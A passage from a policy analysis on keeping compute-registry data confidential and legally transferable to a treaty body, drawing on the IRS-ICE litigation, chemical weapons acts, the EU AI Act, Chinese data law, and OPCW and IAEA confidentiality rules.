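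A purpose limit in an ordinary statute could not have prevented this, because a later Congress can repeal it. The names were available in 1943 because the bureau still had the forms. A compute registry can reduce that risk by deleting what it no longer needs, such as utilisation figures after two years, although inspectors will want to keep enough history to check for chips that disappear. In a war, the government might also want to requisition A's chips, and deleting old records wouldn't stop it from using the current registry to find them.

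The block tables singled out a group even though they complied with a rule keeping individuals' information secret. Any registry that shares figures by county runs the same risk.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

The 2025 agreement between the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) required no change in the law. Congress tightened the secrecy of tax records after the Watergate scandal but left an exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. Under this exception, the request must contain the taxpayer's name and address. The official who receives the data must be "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation and may use them only for that purpose.

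ICE requested the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS disclosed 47,289 of them. It matched 42,695 of these, or 90%, by name and taxpayer number, without checking ICE's address against IRS records. The address field needed only a five- or nine-digit number, which did not have to be a real postcode, according to Raymond's *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026). Thomson Reuters reported a district judge's observation that a request with the address "Don't Care 12345" would have succeeded. ICE named the same employee as its contact on every request, according to *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026), a statement by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, a group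 of legislators who filed a brief against the IRS.

Three lawsuits followed, and the results differ because they challenged different things:

- **The agreement.** In February 2026, the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to block the agreement itself. It held that the tax code probably does let the IRS disclose addresses in response to a proper request.
- **The matching procedure.** In November 2025, a trial court in Washington barred the IRS from sharing further data except in strict compliance with the exception. The D.C. Circuit upheld that order on 8 September 2026, because the procedure did not require a real address and did not limit the data to people working on the particular investigation.
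- **ICE's use of the data.** In February 2026, a trial court in Massachusetts barred ICE and its parent department from viewing or using the addresses they had already received. The government appealed, and Shaw, in *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*, reports its arguments that the law authorises the policy and that the challengers have no standing to sue. The First Circuit heard the case on 7 October. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* describes judges who worried that the government's reading could expose nearly anyone's tax returns.

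The First Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Both preliminary injunctions remain in place, so the IRS can't use the matching procedure and ICE can't use the data it received. But the agreement stands, and the IRS could resume sharing if ICE sent requests that met the law's conditions.

The purpose limit partly worked. Judges enforced it, but only after the IRS had given ICE the addresses of 47,289 people, and a court order can't undo what ICE staff learned from them. The weakness was an exception that officials had applied case by case for decades and then automated. The secrecy provision of the US chemical weapons act, 22 USC 6744, also has an exception for law enforcement, and the drafters of a compute law might copy it without much thought.

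Individual review would protect a compute registry less than it protects taxpayers. ICE could not have written 1.28 million careful requests, so requiring them would have kept most addresses private. But in a country with three compute operators, an agency could obtain the whole registry with three careful requests. A compute law therefore has to specify which investigations qualify, and can't rely on the effort of writing requests to deter the rest.

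### Five safeguards and how they fail

**Access logs** record who opened A's report and when. They deter casual browsing, and they help investigators after a leak if few people had access. They are weak against someone whose job involves searching the data. Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor who leaked the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people, used broad searches to hide what he was looking for. Logs are also no use against a transfer the agency's leaders approved, because it appears in the log as authorised. Someone outside the agency, such as an inspector general, should read them regularly.

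**Separate custody** means that the registry sits in an office with its own staff and computers, away from tax, procurement and export enforcement. BIS would find this difficult because it also investigates export violations, and the same leaders would supervise the registry staff and the investigators. An order can also end the separation. In March 2025, President Trump directed agencies to give officials he designated full access to unclassified records to find waste and fraud, as far as the law allowed. Only a statutory barrier would survive such an order. *Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data*, EIA's notice on access for outside researchers, is a useful model for the technical safeguards because researchers must meet security requirements before they see any data.

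**Criminal penalties** work best against an official who acts alone for money or out of spite. They rarely threaten an official who follows instructions, because the department that approved the transfer belongs to the same government as the prosecutor, and an official who relied on a legal memo can deny acting wilfully. Court rulings can weaken that defence, as when the D.C. Circuit warned that the IRS was "now on notice twice over". A registry law should also punish officials who look at a report without a work reason, as tax law has done since 1997, because the log records such searches, which makes them easier to prove than leaks.

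**Notice to the firm** would let A object before its report goes to another agency and ask a court to stop the transfer. As with public-records requests, this is practical when there are only a few dozen operators. The main weakness is that investigators will want an exception for secret inquiries, sometimes with good reason, since A could move hidden chips if it knew inspectors were coming. A judge could approve each delay in notice for a fixed period. Notice also helps only a firm that can afford to act on it, so C may do nothing even after receiving a clear letter.

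**A ban on use in unrelated proceedings** would stop a tax court or an antitrust judge from accepting A's report as evidence. Officials could still use the report as a lead. A tax inspector who has seen the chip count would know which invoices to demand, and those invoices would be admissible. American law addresses the same problem with compelled testimony. Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), prosecutors who have forced a witness to testify under immunity must prove that their evidence came from a source independent of the testimony. A registry law could put the same burden of proof on the tax office, but A would first have to discover that the office had seen the report.

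The word "unrelated" would need a definition. Prosecuting A for lying in its report is clearly related to the registry. Prosecuting a customer who smuggled A's old chips abroad should probably be treated as related too, because a treaty that counts chips depends on knowing where they went. A dispute over A's depreciation should not be, even if registry data would settle it quickly.

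## Giving the government legal power to pass data abroad

A secrecy rule strict enough to keep operator A's report from the tax office will usually also stop the national authority from sending it to a treaty body. Laws against disclosure rarely distinguish between recipients. Unless an exception applies, an official who sends A's chip count to an international secretariat has disclosed it, just as if they had sent it to operator B. The authority therefore needs a transfer power, a legal provision that permits or requires it to send data it has collected to another recipient (an onward transfer).

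Joining a treaty doesn't necessarily give a government the legal power to pass data abroad. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a government can't use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. If the treaty requires the government to send A's chip count and domestic law forbids it, the government has to break one or the other, and an official who sends the count may be committing a crime.

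### Four possible legal bases

The most reliable legal basis is a statute that implements the treaty. The legislature can use it to specify the data and the recipient, override older secrecy laws and punish leaks. The statute also binds operators that object. But this route can be slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, Congress passed the American implementing act in October 1998, and BIS issued its regulations at the end of 1999. The OPCW received the first declarations from American chemical firms in 2000, about three years late.

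In some countries the treaty itself could give officials the power to pass data abroad. Tanzman and Kellman distinguish monist legal systems, which automatically make treaties part of domestic law, from dualist ones, which generally need legislation. The Dutch system is close to monist, since the constitution lets treaty provisions that bind everyone override conflicting statutes. Britain is dualist, so a compute treaty would give its officials no new powers until Parliament passed legislation. Even in a monist country the treaty would have to be precise, because a duty to "declare national computing capacity" might not authorise officials to send A's address.

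The United States is in between. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty is enforceable domestic law only if Congress implements it or it is "self-executing", meaning it takes effect without legislation. A self-executing treaty prevails over an earlier statute, so it could in principle lift the secrecy that section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act imposes. But the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to "adopt the necessary measures", and a court would probably interpret similar words in a compute treaty as leaving implementation to Congress. American lawyers generally accept that a treaty can't create a federal crime, so penalties for leaks would need a statute even if the treaty were self-executing.

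An executive agreement, which the President makes without a Senate vote, is quicker but less certain. If it rests only on the President's own powers, it probably can't override a secrecy law. In *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an agreement with Canada on seed potatoes because it bypassed a procedure Congress had set. The Supreme Court upheld the result on other grounds.

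Executive agreements work better when Congress has already passed a law authorising transfers under them. American tax law lets the IRS send taxpayers' information to a foreign government under a tax treaty or an agreement on exchanging tax information, but only as far as the treaty or agreement allows. A compute law could authorise transfers under later agreements in the same way. It would have to mention international bodies, since the tax provision covers only foreign governments.

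The firm's consent is the quickest basis for passing data abroad, but it covers the least data. It could support a trial declaration while Congress debates a law. But A can't consent on behalf of its customers, and operators with hidden chips would refuse, so the declaration would leave out much of the data the treaty body most needs.

### The American chemical weapons act, clause by clause

The secrecy provision of the US chemical weapons act, 22 USC 6744, is the most useful model for a compute law, partly because of its flaws. It comes two sections after the U.S. Code's *Prohibition relating to low concentrations of Schedules 2 and 3 chemicals* (1998), which exempts weak mixtures from reporting and routine inspection. The act therefore limits what firms have to report before it sets out who can see the reports.

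Subsection (a) exempts confidential business information from FOIA requests. The exemption covers information that the government "otherwise acquired" as well as information that firms reported. A compute law with the same wording would probably protect an inspector's own estimate of A's capacity, which FOIA's Exemption 4 might not cover.

Under subsection (b)(1), the government "shall" provide information to the OPCW's secretariat or to other states parties, in accordance with the Convention and particularly its annex on confidential information. Since this is a duty, A could not lobby the agency to leave its largest site out of the declaration. The duty also changes with the treaty. Governments can change technical parts of the Convention's annexes without a full amendment, so the amount of data Americans must send could grow without a new vote in Congress.

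The firm gets no notice when its data leave the country under (b)(1). American officials also don't have to check how well the recipient protects the data, because Congress relied on the Convention's own rules for that. This may have been reasonable for the OPCW, whose confidentiality annex already existed in 1998, but a compute law may have to be written before the receiving body has any rules or even a computer system.

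Under subsection (b)(2), any congressional committee with appropriate jurisdiction is entitled to the information if its chairman or senior minority member asks in writing. The minority can therefore check a declaration even if the majority does not want to. Members and staff may not disclose the data unless another law requires or authorises it. But the Constitution protects what members say in debate, so a senator who read A's chip count aloud on the Senate floor could not be prosecuted for it.

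In a compute law, subsection (b)(3) would undo the purpose limit that a registry needs. It requires the government to give information to other federal agencies to enforce the act "or any other law", and to provide it when relevant in any proceeding under such a law. Tax and antitrust authorities could therefore obtain registry data. The court or agency hearing a case would have to keep the data confidential only as far as it could without impairing the proceeding.

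BIS's *Confidential Business Information*, the Part 718 rules that apply the act, describes the duty to provide information as covering only proceedings "under the Act". The act's broader wording prevails because a regulation can't narrow a statute. BIS's own enforcement hearings, at least, are closed to the public unless the judge finds good cause to open them.

Under subsection (c), the government must disclose any information if it decides that doing so is in the national interest. The act doesn't define the national interest. It also doesn't limit who can receive the information, so officials could apparently use this subsection to send data to a government outside the treaty. Part 718 covers such decisions only in response to FOIA requests. Under that part, officials will make them case by case, whereas the statute also permits the release of whole categories of information.

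Before a release under (c), the US National Authority, the government's coordinating office for the Convention, normally has to notify the firm and wait 30 days. If the firm objects, the office must review its reasons and give it a hearing. Suppose A receives notice on 1 March 2027 of a release on 31 March. The office must announce its decision at least 10 days before the release, by 21 March, so A has at most 20 days to find a lawyer, file its objection and attend the hearing. A firm gets no notice if the government decides that notice would be contrary to national security or law enforcement needs.

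Subsection (d) punishes current and former federal officers and employees who knowingly and wilfully give protected information to anyone, in the United States or abroad, who is not authorised to receive it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. The subsection does not mention contractors, and it punishes only disclosure, not trading on the data.

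The wording also gives officials a possible defence. The official must know that subsection (a) prohibits the disclosure, but (a) mentions only disclosure under FOIA. An official who leaked a file to a competitor could therefore claim not to have known that (a) covered it. A court might well reject that argument, since (d) covers disclosure "in any manner", but a compute law can avoid the problem by first forbidding all disclosure and then listing the exceptions.

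Subsection (e) adds forfeiture of the offender's property but mistakenly cites section 229C of the criminal code, which protects pepper spray and other self-defence devices. The editors of the U.S. Code suggest in a footnote that Congress probably meant 229B.

Subsection (f) extends the whole section to employees of the OPCW's secretariat. In practice this is much weaker than it looks, because the staff have immunity from national courts. Tanzman and Kellman point out that a country can penalise them only if the organisation waives that immunity. According to BIS, inspectors' employment contracts also forbid disclosure during their service and for five years afterwards, but the usual penalty for breaking a contract is dismissal rather than prison.

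### The British act and the nuclear protocol

Section 32 of Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* starts with a general prohibition on disclosure, which the American act lacks. One of its eight exceptions is for disclosure "in connection with anything done for the purposes of the Convention", which covers declarations to the OPCW and probably disclosures to a foreign laboratory that analyses a sample. The offence applies to any "person", so it covers contractors, but the maximum sentence is only two years.

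The act permits disclosure to the OPCW but does not require it, and permission has been enough in practice. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996* (2026), the British national authority contacts about 350 organisations a year and sends its declarations through the OPCW's secure online exchange. The authority met every deadline in 2025. An official who is allowed but not required to disclose data could still face pressure from a large operator to leave something out, probably more so in a country with three operators than in one with 350.

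Section 32(5) is the most useful sentence for a compute law. It allows a permitted disclosure "notwithstanding any obligation not to disclose it", so it overrides conflicting contracts and older secrecy laws. This override does not apply when the firm's consent is the only ground for disclosure. If a firm consented to the release of its customer list, a confidentiality duty that protects the customers could still prevent the disclosure.

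The British protection ends when the business closes. That may be sensible for a chemical plant, since a closed plant's production figures have little commercial value. But a bankrupt data centre's chips are likely to end up in someone else's building with the same serial numbers, so the old records could still identify them. A compute law should therefore keep protecting the data after the firm closes.

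Later laws can also widen the exceptions. The *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, part of the response to the September 11 attacks, extends a long list of disclosure powers, including section 32(2), so that public authorities can disclose information for criminal investigations and proceedings in Britain or abroad. Parliament therefore gave chemical firms' data another route out of the country five years after it passed the original act.

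The U.S. Congress' *United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act* takes a different approach. It authorises the President to carry out the IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency more information about nuclear activities, and the duty to send declarations comes from the protocol itself. The act's single sentence on confidentiality exempts from FOIA everything the government acquires under the act. That sentence remains unchanged in the U.S. Code's *Protection of confidentiality of information* (2006). This exemption is broader than the chemical one because the information need not be commercial, so it would cover A's alarm layout.

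| | US chemical weapons act | UK chemical weapons act | US Additional Protocol act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data to the treaty body | Required | Permitted | Authorised as part of carrying out the protocol |
| Express override of other secrecy duties | No | Yes, except where the basis is consent | No |
| Use in other law enforcement | Required, for any law | Permitted for crimes and for import and export restrictions | No rule |
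| Notice to the legislature before a declaration | None | None | 60 days for the first declaration and for changes to the list of sites |
| Maximum prison term for a leak, under the act itself | 5 years | 2 years | None |

The 60-day notice works for nuclear sites because most of the protocol's declarations need updating only once a year. It would be very awkward for compute if updates were due every 90 days, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because officials adding a new site would have 30 days to collect and check the reports before sending the list to Congress. The draft's 14 days' notice of a chip transfer would also become at least 74 days if the chips were going to a site that Congress had not yet seen on a list.

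Congress also excluded from the declarations any current or former Defense or Energy Department site "of direct national security significance". The United States can do this under the Additional Protocol because it is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and accepted the protocol voluntarily. A compute treaty with the same exclusion would leave out some of the fastest supercomputers in the public rankings, because the Energy Department's weapons laboratories run them. It would be easier to copy the act's requirement that security agencies examine each site before the President declares it. This lets the agencies object to a particular entry without exempting their own computers.

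### What Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act would let European authorities send confidential data to foreign regulators but, on its wording, not to a treaty body. Paragraph 5 allows exchanges with "regulatory authorities of third countries" if the Commission or the member state has a confidentiality arrangement with them that guarantees adequate protection. The exchange must also be necessary and comply with the relevant international and trade agreements. The paragraph does not mention international organisations.

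The Council of the EU's *Art. 35* (2019), a negotiating document on checks of products already on the market, reproduces a Commission proposal to exchange confidential information with regulators "or international organisations".

The European Commission's *Sharing and exchanging CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET UE/EU SECRET information* allows an international organisation to receive classified information if it has a need to know and a suitable legal or administrative framework.

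The article starts with a general duty of confidentiality, so an official who sent data to a treaty body would be taking a risk by arguing that paragraph 5 permits one kind of exchange without forbidding others. The legal basis would be stronger if the EU itself joined a compute treaty, because agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states, and the Court of Justice ranks them above ordinary regulations. If only France and Germany joined, they could not use the treaty to escape an EU regulation.

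Article 78 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). They did not change Article 78 but added a purpose limit elsewhere. In the text from the Council of the EU (2026), information that the EU's AI Office collects under its new supervisory powers "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation", which does not include checking compliance with a compute treaty.

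The AI Act would supply little of the information needed for a national declaration. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources they used for training, but it doesn't require operators to list their chips. The EU's data-centre database is closer to a registry, but its secrecy clause has no exception for international bodies. A European compute registry would therefore need its own legal power to send them data.

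### China's data and secrecy laws

Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The fine can reach 5 million yuan in serious cases. The article may not apply to a treaty secretariat, which is not clearly a judicial or law-enforcement body, but a Chinese operator would be unwise to rely on that and send data to an inspector without approval.

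The law is a smaller obstacle when the Chinese government itself makes the declaration. Article 36 requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under China's laws and treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Article 38 requires state bodies to keep business secrets confidential and forbids them from illegally providing such data to others. The transfer would presumably be legal if a Chinese statute or regulation ordered it. Without such an order, Chinese officials would have the same problem as American officials.

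State secrets are harder to pass abroad. The Data Security Law leaves them to the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which covers defence, science and technology, and economic development in very broad terms. The 2010 version required official approval and a secrecy agreement with the recipient before an agency gave state secrets to foreigners. The 2024 revision refers to other state rules for the procedure, so an outsider can't tell from the law alone who would decide whether to allow a transfer. An agency could classify the chip count of a large data centre, particularly if the site held chips that American export controls were meant to keep out of China.

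China could still legally take part. It already declares chemical plants to the OPCW and nuclear activities to the IAEA, and the government can approve a transfer it wants to make. The practical difference is that an American operator can read the transfer power and sue over it, while other governments may have to rely on China's account of which sites it has withheld as secret. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring each state to report how many sites it has left out on security grounds.

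### Two regimes with conditions on the recipient

More than 100 governments exchange details of foreigners' bank accounts under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published in 2014. Before a government receives data, experts from other tax authorities assess its secrecy law, its information security and its ability to detect and punish breaches. A government that falls short can send data but not receive any until it fixes the problems. Data flow automatically between two governments only if each has chosen the other as a partner.

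The conditions still apply after the transfer. The tax convention behind most of these exchanges limits the data mainly to tax authorities and courts, and other uses need the sender's permission. A sender can also stop sending data, as several governments did after Bulgaria's tax agency was hacked in 2019.

A compute treaty could apply the same rule to its states parties. A government with weak security would still declare its chips, but it would receive only national totals for other countries. It might reasonably complain that it could no longer check its rivals' declarations, and poorer governments would probably fail the security standard more often. These are real drawbacks, but sending A's serial numbers to a ministry that can't protect them would be worse.

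The receiving body would need an even stricter assessment than a tax authority, because a compute secretariat would hold every state's declaration in one place. In tax exchange, the OECD's transmission system carries encrypted files from one government to another, with no central store. A thief who breaks into one tax authority therefore gets only that country's own records and what other governments sent it.

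Bank supervisors do have a central store, the International Data Hub at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel (unrelated to the American export bureau with the same initials). During the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors could not see how much the largest banks owed each other. Since 2013, national authorities have collected this data from the largest banks in their own countries and sent it to the hub, which combines it and sends reports back to the authorities.

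The hub operates under an agreement among supervisors and central banks, not a treaty. The agreement governs who receives which reports and how they may use them, and a group from the participating authorities oversees the work. But the agreement can't override national secrecy laws, so each authority needs power under its own country's law to share data. In the United States, 12 USC 3109 lets bank regulators give supervisory information to foreign supervisors "notwithstanding any other provision of law", if the disclosure serves bank supervision and doesn't prejudice American interests. Before disclosing anything, the regulators must, to the extent necessary, obtain the foreign authority's agreement to keep it confidential.

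An arrangement like the hub could suit a few friendly governments that wanted to pool compute data before a treaty existed. They could start quickly and keep out anyone they didn't trust. It would suit rivals much less well, because an authority that stopped sending data would break only an understanding with its colleagues. The hub also had the advantage that banks are used to daily supervision and their supervisors had worked together for decades before they built it.

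### A model clause

For an American compute registry, a transfer clause could combine the duty in the chemical weapons act with the conditions in tax and banking law. It would stand beside the clause that exempts registry data from public requests:

> (a) The Secretary shall send the Secretariat the items in the Schedule that operators report under this Act, at the times the Treaty requires, despite any other law against disclosure.
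>
> (b) The Secretary may add an item to the Schedule only if the Treaty requires it, and only 60 days after notifying Congress.
>
> (c) The Secretary shall send firm-level data only while independent assessors find the Secretariat's security adequate and the Secretariat agrees in writing to (1) use the data only to verify compliance with the Treaty and (2) share them only with governments that meet the same conditions. Otherwise the Secretary shall send national totals.
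>
> (d) The Secretary shall give each operator a copy of its own entry within 10 days of sending it.
>
> (e) No person shall disclose or use the data except as this Act allows. Whoever knowingly violates this subsection commits an offence punishable by up to five years in prison.
>
> (f) This section applies to reports that operators file after it takes effect.

Subsection (a) creates a duty, so a large operator gains nothing by lobbying the Secretary to leave out a site. It names one recipient, so officials cannot use it to send A's report to an ally outside the treaty. The override, which comes from the British act, covers only what operators report under the registry law, so the energy agency's survey answers would keep their own protection.

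The Schedule lists the fields that may leave the country, so Congress can see exactly what it is approving, and the treaty body can't later add customer names on its own. Under (b), the 60-day notice applies to new kinds of data, so officials could add a site or update a chip count without waiting. This avoids the timing problem in the nuclear law.

The treaty also has to contain the conditions in (c). If it required firm-level data regardless of security, a Secretary who sent only totals would break the treaty even while obeying American law. If the Secretary alone appointed the assessors, a government that wanted to hide its capacity could find fault with the secretariat's computers whenever a declaration was due. A panel that the states parties appoint together would be harder to misuse.

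Subsection (d) entitles the operator to notice of a transfer but not to block it. If the entry for A's largest site lists 80,000 chips instead of 60,000, A can report the mistake before inspectors arrive to look for 20,000 chips that don't exist. A right to object before every transfer would protect operators better, but one lawsuit could delay several declarations, since one is due every 90 days. Tanzman and Kellman warn that protections for firms should not hinder a state's duty to submit information.

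The prohibition in (e) covers contractors and people who trade on the data, neither of whom the chemical weapons act covers. It would apply to secretariat staff only if the organisation waived their immunity. The prohibition omits the chemical weapons act's exceptions for enforcing "any other law" and for release in the national interest. If Congress wants investigators to use registry data, it should name the investigations in a separate clause.

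Subsection (f) reduces the risk of compensation claims like Monsanto's, because operators would know when they file that their reports may go abroad. The authority would lose some historical data, but every operator would have to file again within 90 days.

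## Setting the rules at the receiving body: OPCW classes and the IAEA alternative

The model clause would let American officials send A's firm-level data only to a secretariat that protects it and limits who else can see it. A compute treaty therefore needs confidentiality rules for the receiving body before the first declaration arrives. The OPCW and the IAEA have had such rules for decades. OPCW members can obtain information from one another's declarations, while the IAEA largely withholds each country's declarations from the others and reports its own conclusions.

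The chemical industry had some influence on the OPCW's rules. During the negotiations, the main Western industry associations supported a convention in principle but insisted on adequate protection for business information. Their representatives met the negotiators regularly in Geneva, according to IAI, an Italian research institute.

### Three classes and their harm tests

Member states adopted the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality in May 1997, a month after the Convention took effect. OPCW (2017) appears to be the current version, since OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* lists no later revision.

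Information becomes confidential if the state that supplied it designates it as such. The Director-General, who heads the secretariat, can also treat information as confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the working of the Convention. Confidential information then goes into one of three classes, depending on how much damage disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give someone else, such as a competing firm.

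| Class | Harm test | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Disclosure would be prejudicial to the Convention, or to the interests of a state, firm or person | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters, internal working papers |
| Protected | Disclosure may cause them substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes, general cost and sales information, inspection plans and reports |
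| Highly Protected | Disclosure would cause them serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Chemical samples, site plans and photographs, process diagrams, customer lists with the quantities sold |

A's chip count would probably meet the test for Protected, because a competitor could use it to time its own purchases. It would be harder to show that disclosure "would" cause serious damage, especially for a site whose size outsiders can already estimate.

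National declarations appear among the examples for all three classes because each government decides how sensitive its own declaration is. Governments should consider the harm tests, but the examples don't limit their choice. A cautious government can therefore mark its whole declaration Highly Protected.

The OPCW secretariat strictly controls even unclassified data from member states and needs a state's consent before releasing them to the public, according to OPCW (2008), a supplement on confidentiality for national authorities.

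### Who sets the class and who can lower it

The state that supplies information chooses its class. If a document looks confidential but has no label, the Director-General gives it a provisional class and promptly consults the state. When the secretariat writes a document, the author proposes a class and the Director-General makes the final decision.

A document that combines information from several sources must normally have at least the highest class among them. It may need a higher one, because a combination can reveal more than its parts. This rule would be useful for compute, because anyone who saw both A's chip model and its exact power capacity could calculate the chip count. If a government marked each of these Restricted, a secretariat report that contained both should be Protected.

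Operator A has no say in this at the international level. Its national authority chooses the class, and A can only lobby the authority or rely on a domestic rule. In the United States, BIS's policy is to mark all facility information in declarations, reports and Schedule 1 advance notifications "protected". It marks confidential business information that inspectors receive on site "protected" or "highly protected", depending on its sensitivity.

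The American label covers even plant addresses, which BIS's own table doesn't mark as confidential business information. With a uniform label, officials don't have to judge each field, and the label doesn't draw attention to the plants with the most sensitive information. But disclosing an address that appears on a public permit can hardly cause substantial damage, and staff may take the label less seriously if everything carries it. A compute authority with three operators, or even thirty, could label their information more precisely.

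Other governments and senior secretariat staff can ask for a lower class if they have a clear operational need. But the secretariat needs a state's written consent to reclassify or declassify information that state supplied, even after copying it into the secretariat's own documents. The treaty requires the classification system to protect the rights of states that supply confidential information.

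The veto also lets the national authority keep any promise of secrecy it has made to A under domestic law. It could not keep that promise if other governments could vote to lower the classification of A's chip count. The drawback is that a government can keep an obsolete or embarrassing figure classified for as long as it likes.

A class has no end date unless the state sets one when it supplies the information. The Director-General may occasionally ask a state to let old classifications lapse, but the state can refuse. This default protects firms whose governments didn't consider dates. It suits serial numbers but not chip counts, since A's January 2027 count would still be Protected in 2047. A national authority should therefore include an end date with each field, such as the July 2028 review date in the domestic classification. Information doesn't automatically become public when its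 class ends, because release outside the OPCW and its member governments needs separate approval.

### A higher class does not mean fewer recipients

Under the OPCW's system, a class determines how staff store, copy and transmit information. Who receives it depends on who needs it for the Convention, and a high class doesn't block any sharing that the treaty requires. If A's national authority marked the chip count Highly Protected, that wouldn't restrict the count to the secretariat.

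Paragraph 2(b) of the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) requires the secretariat to "routinely" provide states parties with the data they need to be assured that others are complying, including the initial and annual declarations. The policy describes this as an unconditional need to know, and a state can't use confidentiality to block this sharing. A Highly Protected declaration therefore goes to the same governments as a Restricted one, with stricter records of each copy.

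In practice, the secretariat copies declarations for states parties only when they request them. BIS likewise tells American firms that the OPCW may disclose "certain confidential information" from declarations to other states that request it.

The treaty is ambiguous about how much of a commercial declaration other governments can get. The Verification Annex, which sets the detailed reporting and inspection rules, lists what any state can request about plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals. The list includes the site's name, owner and address, its main activities and the names of the chemicals, but not production capacity or the quantities made. Paragraph 2(b) covers declarations "in accordance with" the Verification Annex, which could mean either the listed items alone or the whole declaration.

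For compute, the narrow reading would let a rival government learn that A has three sites and where they are. The broad reading would also let it learn that the sites hold 60,000, 40,000 and 20,000 chips. A compute treaty should list the fields that other governments receive rather than rely on the word "declaration".

Governments that receive OPCW data may use them only in connection with their rights and obligations under the Convention. They must also protect the data at least as well as comparable national information and, if asked, explain how they handle them. This standard is weak because some countries protect comparable national information much better than others. Paragraph 2(b) also doesn't require governments to pass an outside assessment before they receive data, as tax authorities must before they receive foreign bank data.

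The OPCW secretariat cannot control what happens to confidential documents after it delivers them, however careful the delivery. Under the 2008 rules, an accredited diplomat collected verification documents by appointment from a particular room in The Hague, with two staff members present. The rules did not allow delivery by ordinary email, post or courier. The rules for meetings allowed each country one copy of a confidential document. The OPCW has since introduced a secure online exchange and revised its guidance, as its *Declarations Handbook* (2022) describes, but a file is still at risk if the foreign ministry receiving it has a weak computer network.

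Sharing data beyond the member governments is much harder. The OPCW secretariat can't give confidential data about a state to another international organisation unless that state agrees or the OPCW's governing bodies decide to release the data. Even then, the Director-General must first confirm that the recipient can protect it. If a compute treaty's members wanted to refer a suspected violation to the UN Security Council, they would need a similar procedure.

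### Safeguards inside the secretariat

The most effective safeguard is to collect less information. The Confidentiality Annex allows the OPCW to require only the minimum it needs for its work. Under the same principle, a compute treaty that counts chips could not require A's customer list, so the secretariat would not have the list and could not leak it.

Secretariat staff see confidential data only if their work requires it. Each job has a written description that specifies the access it needs, and seniority alone does not grant access. The secretariat must record who opened each confidential item and when, and auditors who don't run the system check how it works. Staff normally need recorded consent from an authorised senior colleague to copy a Highly Protected document, and each copy is numbered.

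The secretariat must also tell a country's government at least 30 days before an employee receives clearance to see confidential information about activities in that country. The government can use the time to raise a concern, for example that the employee recently worked for a competitor of A, although the annex doesn't expressly give it a veto.

The annex permanently forbids staff to disclose confidential information, even after they leave, but their secrecy agreements expire five years after their employment ends. A compute body's agreements should have no time limit, at least for serial numbers and site plans, because a former inspector might otherwise think the duty ends when the agreement expires.

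As far as effective verification allows, the OPCW also stores information about facilities under codes, so that a file doesn't directly identify the plant. Codes would protect operator C better than operator A, because many sites around the world might hold about 5,000 chips but very few hold 60,000. An analyst could probably identify A's largest site from its chip count and a public list of data centres.

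Photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only at a particular plant can stay locked up there instead of going to the secretariat. The OPCW doesn't formally classify these documents, but inspectors must treat them as carefully as those classified Highly Protected.

During a visit, inspectors may not record confidential information unrelated to compliance, or take away anything the state considers confidential unless the state has a copy. If equipment has picked up unrelated secrets, inspectors can clean it, leave detachable parts behind or, as a last resort, leave the whole device at the site. In a data centre, an inspector's laptop might have to stay if it had recorded network traffic while testing a chip. The policy prohibits using these measures to impede or delay an inspection.

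### How the IAEA keeps declarations closed

The IAEA's main confidentiality rule is paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, its model safeguards agreement for countries without nuclear weapons. The agency may not publish or communicate information it obtains through the agreement "to any State, organization or person", apart from a few exceptions. IAEA guidance and the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the model agreement both have this wording.

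One exception lets the agency give specific information about a country to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it, but only as far as the agency's safeguards work requires. The Board consists of 35 member governments, which may see figures for individual sites when, for instance, they consider a suspected violation. But no government, even one on the Board, has a general right to see another country's declaration.

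Another exception covers summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards, and its rules have become stricter. The 1968 version of an earlier system, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), let the Board publish summary lists of safeguarded items on its own authority. Under INFCIRC/153, from the early 1970s, the countries concerned must also agree.

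The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, separately forbids staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" they learn through their work, as quoted in a 2021 agency circular.

The Additional Protocol gave the IAEA much more information to protect. Countries that accept it describe every building on each nuclear site, supply a map and report their general plans for the next ten years. The safeguards agreement's secrecy clause also covers this information, because the Protocol carries over all of the agreement's provisions that are compatible with its own. According to an official statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA was updating its confidentiality rules as the Protocol came in because some of the new measures were potentially sensitive.

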